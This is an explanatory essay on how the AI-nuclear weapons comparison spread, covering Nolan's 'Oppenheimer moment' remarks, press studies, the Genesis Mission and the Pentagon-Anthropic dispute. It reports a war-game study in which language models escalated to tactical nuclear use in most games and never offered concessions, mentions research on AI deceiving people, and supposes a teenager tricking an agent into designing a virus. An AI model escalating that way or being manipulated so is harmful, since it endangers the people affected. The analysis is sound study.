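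Some researchers may well have used the phrase, given how much interest in Oppenheimer there already was in the field. But they were talking to a man who was making a film about Oppenheimer, which would tempt almost anyone to bring him up. We can't tell from Nolan's account whether they used the phrase among themselves, how many used it, or whether he or they said it first. His account is decent evidence that the comparison appealed to people in AI, but weak evidence of how seriously they took it.

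Todd pressed Nolan on whether Silicon Valley really thought this was an Oppenheimer moment. Nolan paused, answered "They say that they do", and chuckled, according to *Hollywood 2023* (2023), an account of the panel on the film critic Emanuel Levy's website. The Verge also recorded the laugh. Weiss gives the reply without it, which makes Nolan sound reassured, and Rolling Stone UK and Euronews left out the exchange. Nolan went on to say that it was helpful to have the idea in the conversation and that he hoped the thinking would continue. He seems to have been doubtful about Silicon Valley rather than contemptuous of it, but readers of the shorter reports would not have learned that he had doubts.

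### Nolan's reservations

Nolan had a more substantial doubt about whether AI could be controlled the way states control nuclear weapons. In a Guardian interview (Milmo, 2023, *Nolan highlights 'parallels' between Oppenheimer and AI experts*), he said that Oppenheimer's call for international control had "sort of come true", even though many more weapons had appeared in more countries. He found it hard to see the same principles working for something that doesn't require "massive industrial processes", though that description of AI is open to dispute. He also thought the United Nations had become a "very diminished" force.

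Nolan, the best-known user of the comparison, thought that AI researchers were in Oppenheimer's position but doubted that the remedy Oppenheimer wanted would work for them. The Guardian's headline mentioned the "parallels", and its opening sentence reported his doubt. Pride's *Christopher Nolan Warns AI Is Today's 'Oppenheimer Moment'* retold the interview, and its introduction advertised "a dire warning about what mankind is facing".

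His other reservation was about how people talk about AI. In the WIRED interview he said that anyone who endorses the view that AI is "all-powerful" also endorses the view that it can relieve people of responsibility, including those who make and use it. He had watched companies use the word "algorithm" to avoid responsibility and thought they were now doing the same with "AI".

This is a good argument against much of the coverage Nolan inspired, especially the headlines in which AI itself reaches an Oppenheimer moment. It also applies to the stronger nuclear comparisons, because a reader who thinks of AI as a force on the scale of the bomb is already partway to seeing it as all-powerful. Nolan wanted the bomb to make people think about accountability, but it can just as easily make them feel helpless. He doesn't seem to have noticed this problem, or at least he never raised it in these interviews.

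### A study of the publicity

The communication scholar Hallgren (2025) is suspicious of stories about anguished decision-makers. Her article *Destroyer of Worlds*, in the International Journal of Communication, discusses the film alongside another event of July 2023, President Joe Biden's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and more than a hundred countries have banned them.

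She studies the film and its marketing, interviews that Nolan and Biden gave in July and August 2023, and press coverage of both events. She reads selected passages closely, using critical discourse analysis, which studies how language and power shape each other. She combines this with conjunctural analysis, which treats events that happen together as products of the same political and cultural moment. She does not count articles or question audiences.

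Hallgren argues that both stories follow one powerful man through an agonising choice. Biden told CNN that sending the weapons was "not an easy decision". Nolan told PBS that he wanted to portray Oppenheimer with "understanding" rather than "judgment", and that the physicist had "no choice" in a race against the Nazis. Told this way, the stories focus on how hard the decision was, and the man making it seems to have the most at stake.

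Technical detail takes up much of the remaining space. Reporters explained how Nolan had filmed an atomic explosion without computer graphics, and others drew diagrams of how a cluster bomb opens. The coverage largely leaves out the people underneath the bombs. Hallgren calls the result "moral ambivalence", meaning the absence of a clear ethical position. She thinks it makes violence easier to accept by presenting it as a hard problem for clever people.

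Her main example from the film is the scene in which Oppenheimer addresses a cheering crowd at Los Alamos after the bombing of Hiroshima and imagines the skin peeling from their bodies. This is the closest the film comes to showing the victims, but the people in the scene are his American colleagues.

Hallgren also reports defences of this choice. The critic Justin Chang argued in the Los Angeles Times that refusing to re-enact Japanese suffering for the camera was a form of rigour, and Nolan said that leaving Oppenheimer's point of view would "betray the terms of the storytelling". The pairing with Biden is the weaker part of her case. It rests heavily on two things happening in the same month, and she offers no evidence that audiences came away morally undecided. *Risky Business*, an essay from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also criticises Nolan for never showing what the bomb did to the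 two cities and never giving Oppenheimer "a clear reckoning with his guilt".

Hallgren doesn't discuss AI, but her argument applies well to the phrase Nolan made famous. A story about researchers having their Oppenheimer moment is about how the researchers feel. It has no obvious place for the screenwriter who loses work to a chatbot, or for anyone else the technology affects. Nolan's remarks in New York partly escape this criticism, because he linked the strikes to his argument and said that people who innovate with technology must "maintain accountability". Several reports included that part of his answer, but it rarely appeared in headlines.

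### After the release

By the autumn, institutions in Washington were treating Nolan as worth hearing on technology in general, although he had told Mecklin, "I'm not a scientist". On 15 November 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans helped to found in 1945, gave him one of its public service awards. The federation credited him with bringing the threat of nuclear weapons back into public discussion, and its citation did not mention AI (Federation of American Scientists, 2023).

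Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, two senators then leading the Senate's work on AI, received awards at the same ceremony, though for a law that funds computer-chip manufacturing and scientific research. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, received hers partly for work on governing AI. Nolan "briefly jousted" on stage with Young about AI regulation, according to *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (2023), an interview in The Atlantic.

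TechRadar made Nolan's line about researchers a quote of the day in July 2026, three years after the publicity campaign, and introduced him as the director of his new film, *The Odyssey*. The article connects the line to research on AI systems that deceive people, and acknowledges that the parallel with nuclear weapons has flaws. Its headline correctly credits the phrase to AI researchers but treats it as a sign of how much AI will change the world, whereas Nolan used it in 2023 to ask who would be responsible.

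## How common is the comparison in the press, and does it change what readers think?

The New York Times in the United States, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil all commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or with climate change between June 2020 and September 2023. This finding comes from *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of an article in the journal Digital Journalism by João Magalhães of that university and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen. The study period starts more than two years before ChatGPT's release and ends two months after Nolan's film opened.

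The summary gives no figure for "commonly", and it doesn't separate comparisons with nuclear weapons from those with the climate. The finding does count against the idea that the nuclear comparison is just an American habit, since newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil used it too, and neither country has ever built an atomic bomb. Those newspapers may still have got the comparison from Americans, because journalists everywhere were quoting the same few executives.

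Magalhães and Smit asked whether journalists had simply hyped AI and concluded that they mostly hadn't. They describe an outlook of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which journalists wrote as though AI was bound to transform society but left open whether the result would be good or bad. The nuclear comparison suits this outlook well because in 1945 nobody could uninvent the bomb, but what governments would do with it was still undecided.

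Their other term, "mediated technological drama", describes how the newspapers presented AI as a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens for power over the technology. Journalists also take part in the drama, because their choice of characters and conflicts affects how the public and regulators understand AI. The summary gives the nuclear comparison as an example of this drama, since it expresses fears about human survival.

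Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people calling for "radical resistance". This is a fair criticism of Altman's use of the comparison, which assumed that someone would build the technology. It works less well against Yudkowsky, who was willing to bomb data centres to stop it from being built.

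In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek (2026) views elite American newspapers more favorably, crediting their journalists with putting biased narratives about AI in context and balancing them.

### Measuring alarm

A larger study measured how much alarm grew in the coverage, though it didn't count nuclear comparisons specifically. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles date from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

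The researchers used software to label every sentence containing the term "AI" with "semantic frames", which are much narrower than the frames Entman described. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles people and things play in it. The word "warning", for example, implies someone who warns and something they warn about. The software labels the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as a Warning, with artists as the speakers.

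After ChatGPT's release, the average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings tripled as a share of all frames.

The Weapon frame's share of coverage, however, barely changed. The software found the frame 55 times before the release and 425 times afterwards, about 0.11 per cent of all frames in both periods. The Catastrophe frame's share didn't grow either. If nuclear comparisons had taken over AI news in the spring of 2023, both shares would probably have grown.

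This is only indirect evidence. Articles about armed drones can also trigger the Weapon frame, and the researchers' hand-coded sample contained fewer sentences about military AI after the release. Nuclear comparisons could have replaced those sentences without changing the total. The software would also have missed the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", which doesn't mention a weapon. And coverage of AI grew so much that general news readers would have seen far more talk of AI and weapons than before.

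The hand-coded sample gives the best available figure for existential risk (danger to humanity's survival). Two annotators, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the release and 200 from after. The table gives both annotators' counts for the main kinds of danger they attributed to AI.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT (of 200) | After ChatGPT (of 200) |
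|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| Unspecified or broad dangers | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Jobs | 6 and 5 | 11 and 16 |

Existential risk appeared in about 11 per cent of the danger-related sentences before the release and about 17 per cent afterwards. But among sentences that presented AI as a source of danger, the share about existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter, because other worries grew faster. After the release, more than half of these sentences were about crime or cheating, or named no specific danger.

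Many nuclear comparisons could fall into that last group because they are vague. An annotator could reasonably count "AI is more dangerous than nukes" as an unspecified danger, for example, because it leaves out what AI would do and to whom. The 17 per cent figure is therefore a poor substitute for a count of nuclear comparisons. It is also too early to show the effects of the extinction statement or the film, because the researchers stopped collecting articles on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety released the statement.

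Ryazanov and colleagues also provide some support for the view that reporters got the comparison from their sources. Frames for statements and for people in leadership positions grew faster than frames overall. Earlier work they cite suggests that AI news was already concentrated among a few sources and reporters, which would let a handful of enthusiasts make a comparison familiar. In one study of American and British coverage over 30 years, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. In another, Cade Metz, the reporter who published Altman's remark about the Manhattan Project, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in the sample.

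### Existential risk comes fifth

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, which includes the extinction statement, the film and the year after both. The researchers started with links to 1.2 million English-language articles and kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating. Paywalls and dead links prevented them from downloading most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

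The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find articles that described effects of AI and to summarise each negative effect separately. Before the full run, they compared the model's choice of relevant articles with a person's on a sample of 300, and it did reasonably well. The model produced 47,731 summaries.

Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. Societal risks ranked first, followed by risks to legal and other rights, unsafe content, and cognitive risks.

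This ranking is compatible with the headlines of 2023, although the two seem to conflict. A count of harms gives the same weight to a headline above a picture of a mushroom cloud as to a sentence in the ninth paragraph. It can also miss comparisons to the bomb, because a comparison is not itself a harm. When an article makes one, a model asked to list harms might output "extinction", "an arms race", or nothing. The ranking shows that most reporting on AI harms was about other things, but not how often journalists mentioned the bomb.

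In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the morals of 8,924 news articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to state each article's moral in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. The moral of an article about a biased hiring program, for instance, might be that companies should test their software before trusting it.

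North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to teach caution than articles from other regions. Their most distinctive keywords included "skepticism", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which suit a story about a careless company better than one about a doomsday weapon. Articles from other regions emphasized progress and cooperation more.

Much of this difference may have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman also analysed 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, and North American news was more negative in that group too. They estimated that 40.8 per cent of those North American articles were negative, compared with 33.1 per cent of the North American articles about AI. After they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

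Adjusting for mood could remove some real concern about AI, because the same two models judged both the moral and the mood of each article, and an article whose moral is caution will usually sound negative. The comparison with other news avoids this problem, so it is more convincing. It suggests that part of what looks like American dread of AI is the ordinary tone of American news, and a writer used to that tone may well find it natural to compare AI to the bomb.

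### What readers worried about

Content studies don't measure how readers react. A common fear is that stories of human extinction distract readers from the damage AI is already doing, as Emily Bender argued. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025.

Researchers ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers compared how worried people were about different risks.

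Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it. But participants remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs, and reading about extinction didn't make them care less about these. Gilardi concluded that public debate about the risks "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence against the distraction argument as it applies to readers. It is weaker evidence about editors, who have limited space, and legislators, who have limited time, so a story about extinction could still displace other stories for them. The sentences that Ryazanov and colleagues coded are slightly reassuring about editors, because crime and jobs made up more of the discussion of AI's dangers than existential risk did, at least until May 2023.

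Hoes and Gilardi, however, tested headlines about existential risk. A nuclear comparison conveys that AI could kill everyone, but it also suggests remedies, which differ from reader to reader. An experiment that measured only worry would record no difference between two equally frightened people, even if one wanted inspectors and the other wanted to win the AI race.

A direct test would hold the danger constant and change only the comparison. Researchers could give everyone the same article about a possible AI disaster, except that one version would compare AI to nuclear weapons, another to a pandemic and a third to nothing. They would then ask readers which policies they support. They would also need to repeat the test over time, because participants in an online experiment see a few headlines in one sitting, while newspaper readers have seen this comparison for years.

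### The war games

The King's College London study behind the "bloodthirsty" headline of February 2026 tested language models in a simulated nuclear crisis and didn't compare AI with nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each model played the leader of an invented superpower in a world loosely based on the early Cold War. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all.

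On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenario set a time limit in 12 of the 21 games.

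Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for limited strikes, were used in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing.

A game counted towards the 95 per cent if either side crossed the tactical threshold even once, so the figure doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons on 95 per cent of their turns, or that they usually destroyed the other side's cities. Choosing any option above the threshold on the ladder also counted, and some of those options only threaten a larger strike. An all-out nuclear attack happened only three times.

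Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one of those three cases. The other two were accidents, caused by a rule that Payne had built into the game to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher on the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program turned both into all-out war.

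The problem with this rule is that accidents could only make things worse, whereas in a real crisis orders can also fail to arrive and missiles can fail to launch. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some could have pushed a demonstration over the tactical threshold, so the 95 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. Payne is open about what happened to GPT-5.2, but he contradicts his own account when he writes that it "proved willing" to reach the top of the ladder.

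But accidents can't explain everything. The ladder included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Payne also quotes calm arguments for limited nuclear strikes from the models' output.

A more basic objection is that the game rewarded escalation, and that the instructions described one of the leaders as erratic and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions, and that each of them played both sides. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. This is arguably the most useful result in the study, because a model that looks restrained in one test can become aggressive when a tester adds a time limit.

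Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by other researchers, cites his work and covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

### From war game to news story

New Scientist reported the study first. Axios, Vox and the public radio programme On the Media had all covered it within ten days, according to *AI Hype Goes Nucular*, a hostile essay on Substack. Newsweek's headline, "AI Chooses Nuclear Option in 95% of War Simulations", was fairly close to what Payne had counted. AI Frontiers later wrote that the models had reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions rather than of simulations. The Substack essay includes a third version, from a friend of the writer who had read that 95 per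 cent of AI models deploy nuclear weapons in war games, although Payne had tested only three models.

A New York Post headline called the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. No humans played in Payne's games, so he compared the models with the historical record, in which no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The headline might still be right. In an earlier experiment that Payne cites, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive.

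The word "bloodthirsty" also moves the story from AI that commands weapons much closer to AI that is like a bomb, because it places the danger in the AI's character. A reader could easily finish the story thinking scientists had measured AI and found it to be 95 per cent dangerous.

Fiction and current events both helped readers connect AI with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers attributes the attention the study received to a long tradition of stories that combine the two, from the 1957 film *The Invisible Boy* to the *Terminator* series. The Substack essay points out that the story of the imaginary nuclear war spread while Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government, having told the Pentagon that its models weren't reliable enough to carry out strikes without human supervision.

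*AI Hype Goes Nucular* makes the opposite complaint to most critics of frightening AI news. It argues that calling chatbots wicked flatters them by implying that they are clever enough to be wicked, which helps the companies that sell them. That is a good point about the word "bloodthirsty". The essay's argument that the results are meaningless because computers can't reason is less convincing. If an official relied on a model's advice to launch in a crisis, the consequences would be the same whether or not the model had understood the question.

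Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs [large language models] should make nuclear decisions". He is more concerned that officials will use them for related tasks, such as choosing targets or judging how an enemy will respond.

The episode also shows why nuclear comparisons are hard to count. A researcher searching newspaper archives for articles that mention both AI and nuclear weapons would find dozens of reports on Payne's games, and would have to read each one to see whether it also likened AI to the bomb.

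## What did the comparison imply about state control of AI?

Some Americans who compared AI with the bomb wanted their government to fund a race against China and win it. Others wanted it to control what AI companies build and who may use it, on the grounds that no government would let a private firm keep its own nuclear arsenal. AI companies could easily accept the first demand, which promised them contracts. The second became a real prospect in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to change its terms.

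### A race for the government to win

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024, reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). It was therefore likely to see AI as a contest between the United States and China. The prize was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats people at every kind of mental task.

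MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the AGI programme was the commission's top recommendation out of 32. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. It also wanted Congress to let the government sign broad, multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Neither measure would take the technology away from its owners. The commission gave no specific investment plan, and its recommendation committed no money because it can only advise.

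As energy secretary, Chris Wright had a department and a budget. Laskey reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright visited Los Alamos three weeks after taking office and, standing outside Oppenheimer's old house, told the press that the major race was now in AI and that the United States had to come out ahead. On 28 February 2025, at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, Wright told reporters that the country was "at the start" of "Manhattan Project 2".

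Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which hosted the visit, described Wright as "calling for" a Manhattan Project 2 in *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. That implies the government still has to start the project, and presumably pay for it, but Wright thought it had already begun. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), a collaboration session involving more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees began that day. The public radio station WPLN reported a more practical promise, that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI.

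The slogan that AI is a second Manhattan Project was popular on social media. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* covered Wright's post of 15 July 2025, "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", and noted that the American military had used the first project's weapons against Japan. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the Energy Department's version, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". According to PC Gamer, the slogan puzzled nuclear specialists who spoke to Wired.

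### The Genesis Mission

Donald Trump made the comparison somewhat more concrete on 24 November 2025, when he signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order is about using AI for science, and AGI does not appear in it. The Department of Energy must combine its supercomputers, data and laboratories into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. He gained no power over private AI companies, which take part by agreement. He must also write clear policies on who owns the resulting inventions. The order is "subject to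 the availability of appropriations", so Congress would have to approve any new money.

Reporters repeated the comparison with small changes. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* used the moon landings in its headline instead. The article likened the race for AI dominance to the Manhattan Project, whereas the order likened the effort the country needs to make to it. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration were comparing the mission to the Manhattan Project in scale, a word the order does not use. Gizmodo's *The ‘Genesis Mission’* called the order Trump's "most grandiose AI executive order yet" but conceded that there was "a real plan here, of sorts".

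Scale is the easiest of these comparisons to check. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, found in 2026 that the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited teams to compete for another $294 million. Most of this money came from the department's ordinary budget. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, or more than $30 billion today.

The White House asked Congress for another $1.2 billion for a new office that would set up AI supercomputers. FedScoop reported that the same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 13 per cent. Tech Policy Press reported that it would also cut the National Science Foundation, which has funded decades of research behind today's AI, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. That cut would be nearly eight times the $614 million in Genesis awards and competitions. The House of Representatives signalled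 that it would not provide the $1.2 billion, so the comparison had evidently not persuaded it that the project was a war effort.

IFP supports the programme but complained that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". The 26 challenges range from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records, and some concern nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy did set an overall aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, but success will be much harder to verify than it was for the atomic bomb.

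Other critics worried that talk of a race discourages dissent. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the power of large technology companies, argued that such talk makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the Manhattan Project. An opinion piece in Common Dreams used the project's history to argue against racing, noting that fear of a Nazi bomb kept scientists at work even though the threat had largely subsided, and that wartime secrecy silenced those who objected. That history is a good reason to ask how the government would find out if China were not a real rival, though it doesn't show that this is the case.

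### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still barred the military from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human decision, or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

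Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology of the dispute from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and demanded that the company accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

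Hegseth could threaten to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work and might frighten off other customers. He also warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that he reportedly thought would let him force the company to hand over its technology. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second implied that the military needed it.

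The Trump administration stopped working with Anthropic and turned to OpenAI. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Defense Department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal grounds, and the rulings conflict. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the Pentagon could continue removing Claude and could bar contractors from using it on defence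 work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Huamani's headline used the government's word, "label", while Reuters used the harsher "blacklisting" in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. This fear has little to do with nuclear weapons, since an army would have the same worry about a supplier that might tamper with the software in its lorries. Commentators made the nuclear argument for the Pentagon's side.

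### Ben Thompson's argument

The most influential version came from Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business. Gruber (2026), on the blog Daring Fireball, quoted the central passage on 2 March. The argument goes like this:

1. Amodei has publicly compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons.
2. Weapons that powerful limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, Thompson wrote, but it can't bomb North Korea.
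3. If a private company developed such a weapon and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would "absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company".
4. So if AI is heading that way, Anthropic can leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson accepted that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the US military. His argument was about where AI was going and relied on Amodei's predictions, so anyone who thinks Amodei exaggerates can reject it. But it was awkward for Amodei and for other executives who had spent years using the comparison to show how much their work mattered.

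Thompson said in an interview that his argument was descriptive and that he was not endorsing the Pentagon's conduct, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026). He was critical of the administration's approach to digital surveillance. The column is harder to read as pure description. When he wrote that an independent power structure "simply isn't tolerable", he could have been predicting what the government would do or judging what it should do. He also objected that Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public", which only matters if the question is who ought to decide. In Stratechery's weekly round-up, Sharp and Thompson (2026) called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable and misaligned with reality".

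Readers took the column as more than description. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called it a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations, and asked whether elected leaders or the heads of defence contractors should set defence policy.

Torenberg (2026), who works for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, turned the argument into a story in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*. In the story, Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, which sells fast food and weapons. In 1945 he rings President Truman to say that the company has two working atomic bombs. Truman wants to buy them, but Oppenheimer will allow only a demonstration over an uninhabited area, and the bomb he ships will have a switch that disarms it near a population centre. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal and can turn the switch off.

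Torenberg admits that Truman's best response isn't obvious, but he thinks people who object to the government having such a weapon must explain who deserves it more. He draws on a scene in Nolan's film where Truman tells Oppenheimer that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg thus changes the meaning of "Oppenheimer moment" again, from Nolan's question about what scientists are responsible for to a question about who gives the orders.

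Torenberg's story depends on Truman having no other supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon could also buy from OpenAI, and did. A supplier can dictate terms only to a customer who has no alternative, so Anthropic's refusal looks more like an ordinary lost contract than the story allows. Torenberg could reply that this would change if one company pulled far ahead of the rest.

That possibility troubled the economics writer Noah Smith, who calls Amodei a personal friend but sided with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Smith argued that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force to make laws and keep people safe. Americans may own guns, but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. People in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith wrote that if they are right and AI stays under its makers'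 control, a few executives would rule the world as "warlords". He expects any state to try to seize control before that happens, and he advises Anthropic to submit.

Smith's argument is clearer than Thompson's about what would justify the state, but it fits the dispute poorly. He says that demanding full control over frontier AI is like demanding the right to own nuclear weapons, but Anthropic had demanded only two exceptions in a contract. Declining to take part in surveillance doesn't break the state's monopoly on force either, since the company wasn't using force against anyone.

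Smith also argues, as Thompson does not, that if AI is a weapon, the public already has it. He imagines an angry teenager who tricks an AI agent into designing a lethal virus and ordering it from a laboratory. He asks why nobody licenses such agents as they would a weapon. His partial answer is that cars can also kill crowds, but the economy can't do without them. On this view, controlling Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon would leave most of the danger in place.

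Smith also quotes an objection from the policy writer Dean Ball, who agreed that companies probably shouldn't set military policy through contracts. But Ball noted that the Biden and Trump administrations had both accepted these terms, and that a government that changed its mind could have cancelled the contract. He argued that by threatening the company's survival instead, the government told every business in America that private property lasts only until the government wants it. Smith replied that the state's monopoly on force matters more than law or property. That is true if AI is already a weapon that threatens this monopoly, but otherwise it is an alarming position.

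### Why only one company?

The most thorough reply to Thompson came from the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI. Wiblin (2026) accepted that powerful states tend to behave as Thompson described, but objected that Thompson moved from calling the Pentagon's behaviour predictable to treating it as acceptable. Wiblin overstates this when he accuses Thompson of "literally arguing" that might can make an action right. Thompson did write "might makes right", but he was explaining what he thinks international law amounts to. The charge better fits the column's conclusion, which gives Anthropic no legitimate way to refuse.

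Wiblin then considered the argument as a claim about motives. He asked what a government would do if it had just realised that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons. He thought it would deal with the whole industry, guard against leaks to China, ask Congress for legislation and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the US government punished one company, the one that had done most to work with it and warn it of this risk. Others, such as OpenAI and xAI, had offered looser terms, but that did not make them less able to build a dangerous weapon.

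A defender of the Pentagon could answer that it punished Anthropic because only Anthropic had refused. That explains the punishment as a contract dispute, which does not require the nuclear comparison, because governments quarrel with suppliers over much less. According to Wiblin, the government also accepted OpenAI's conditions for ending a contract, which were the same ones it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. The Energy Department's behaviour supports the same conclusion. The Pentagon had expelled Anthropic as a security risk, but the Energy Department had enlisted it in the Genesis Mission, its new Manhattan Project. IFP lists Anthropic, along with OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, among at least 24 organisations that have signed agreements to support the mission.

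Wiblin was less convincing on democracy. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, had argued that even a seemingly harmless term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should make that decision. Wiblin conceded that this might be a good reason to find another supplier. He then cited a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to oppose it, but this doesn't settle Luckey's question of who should decide. Wiblin is more convincing when he says that forcing people to work on projects they think immoral is more typical of dictatorships.

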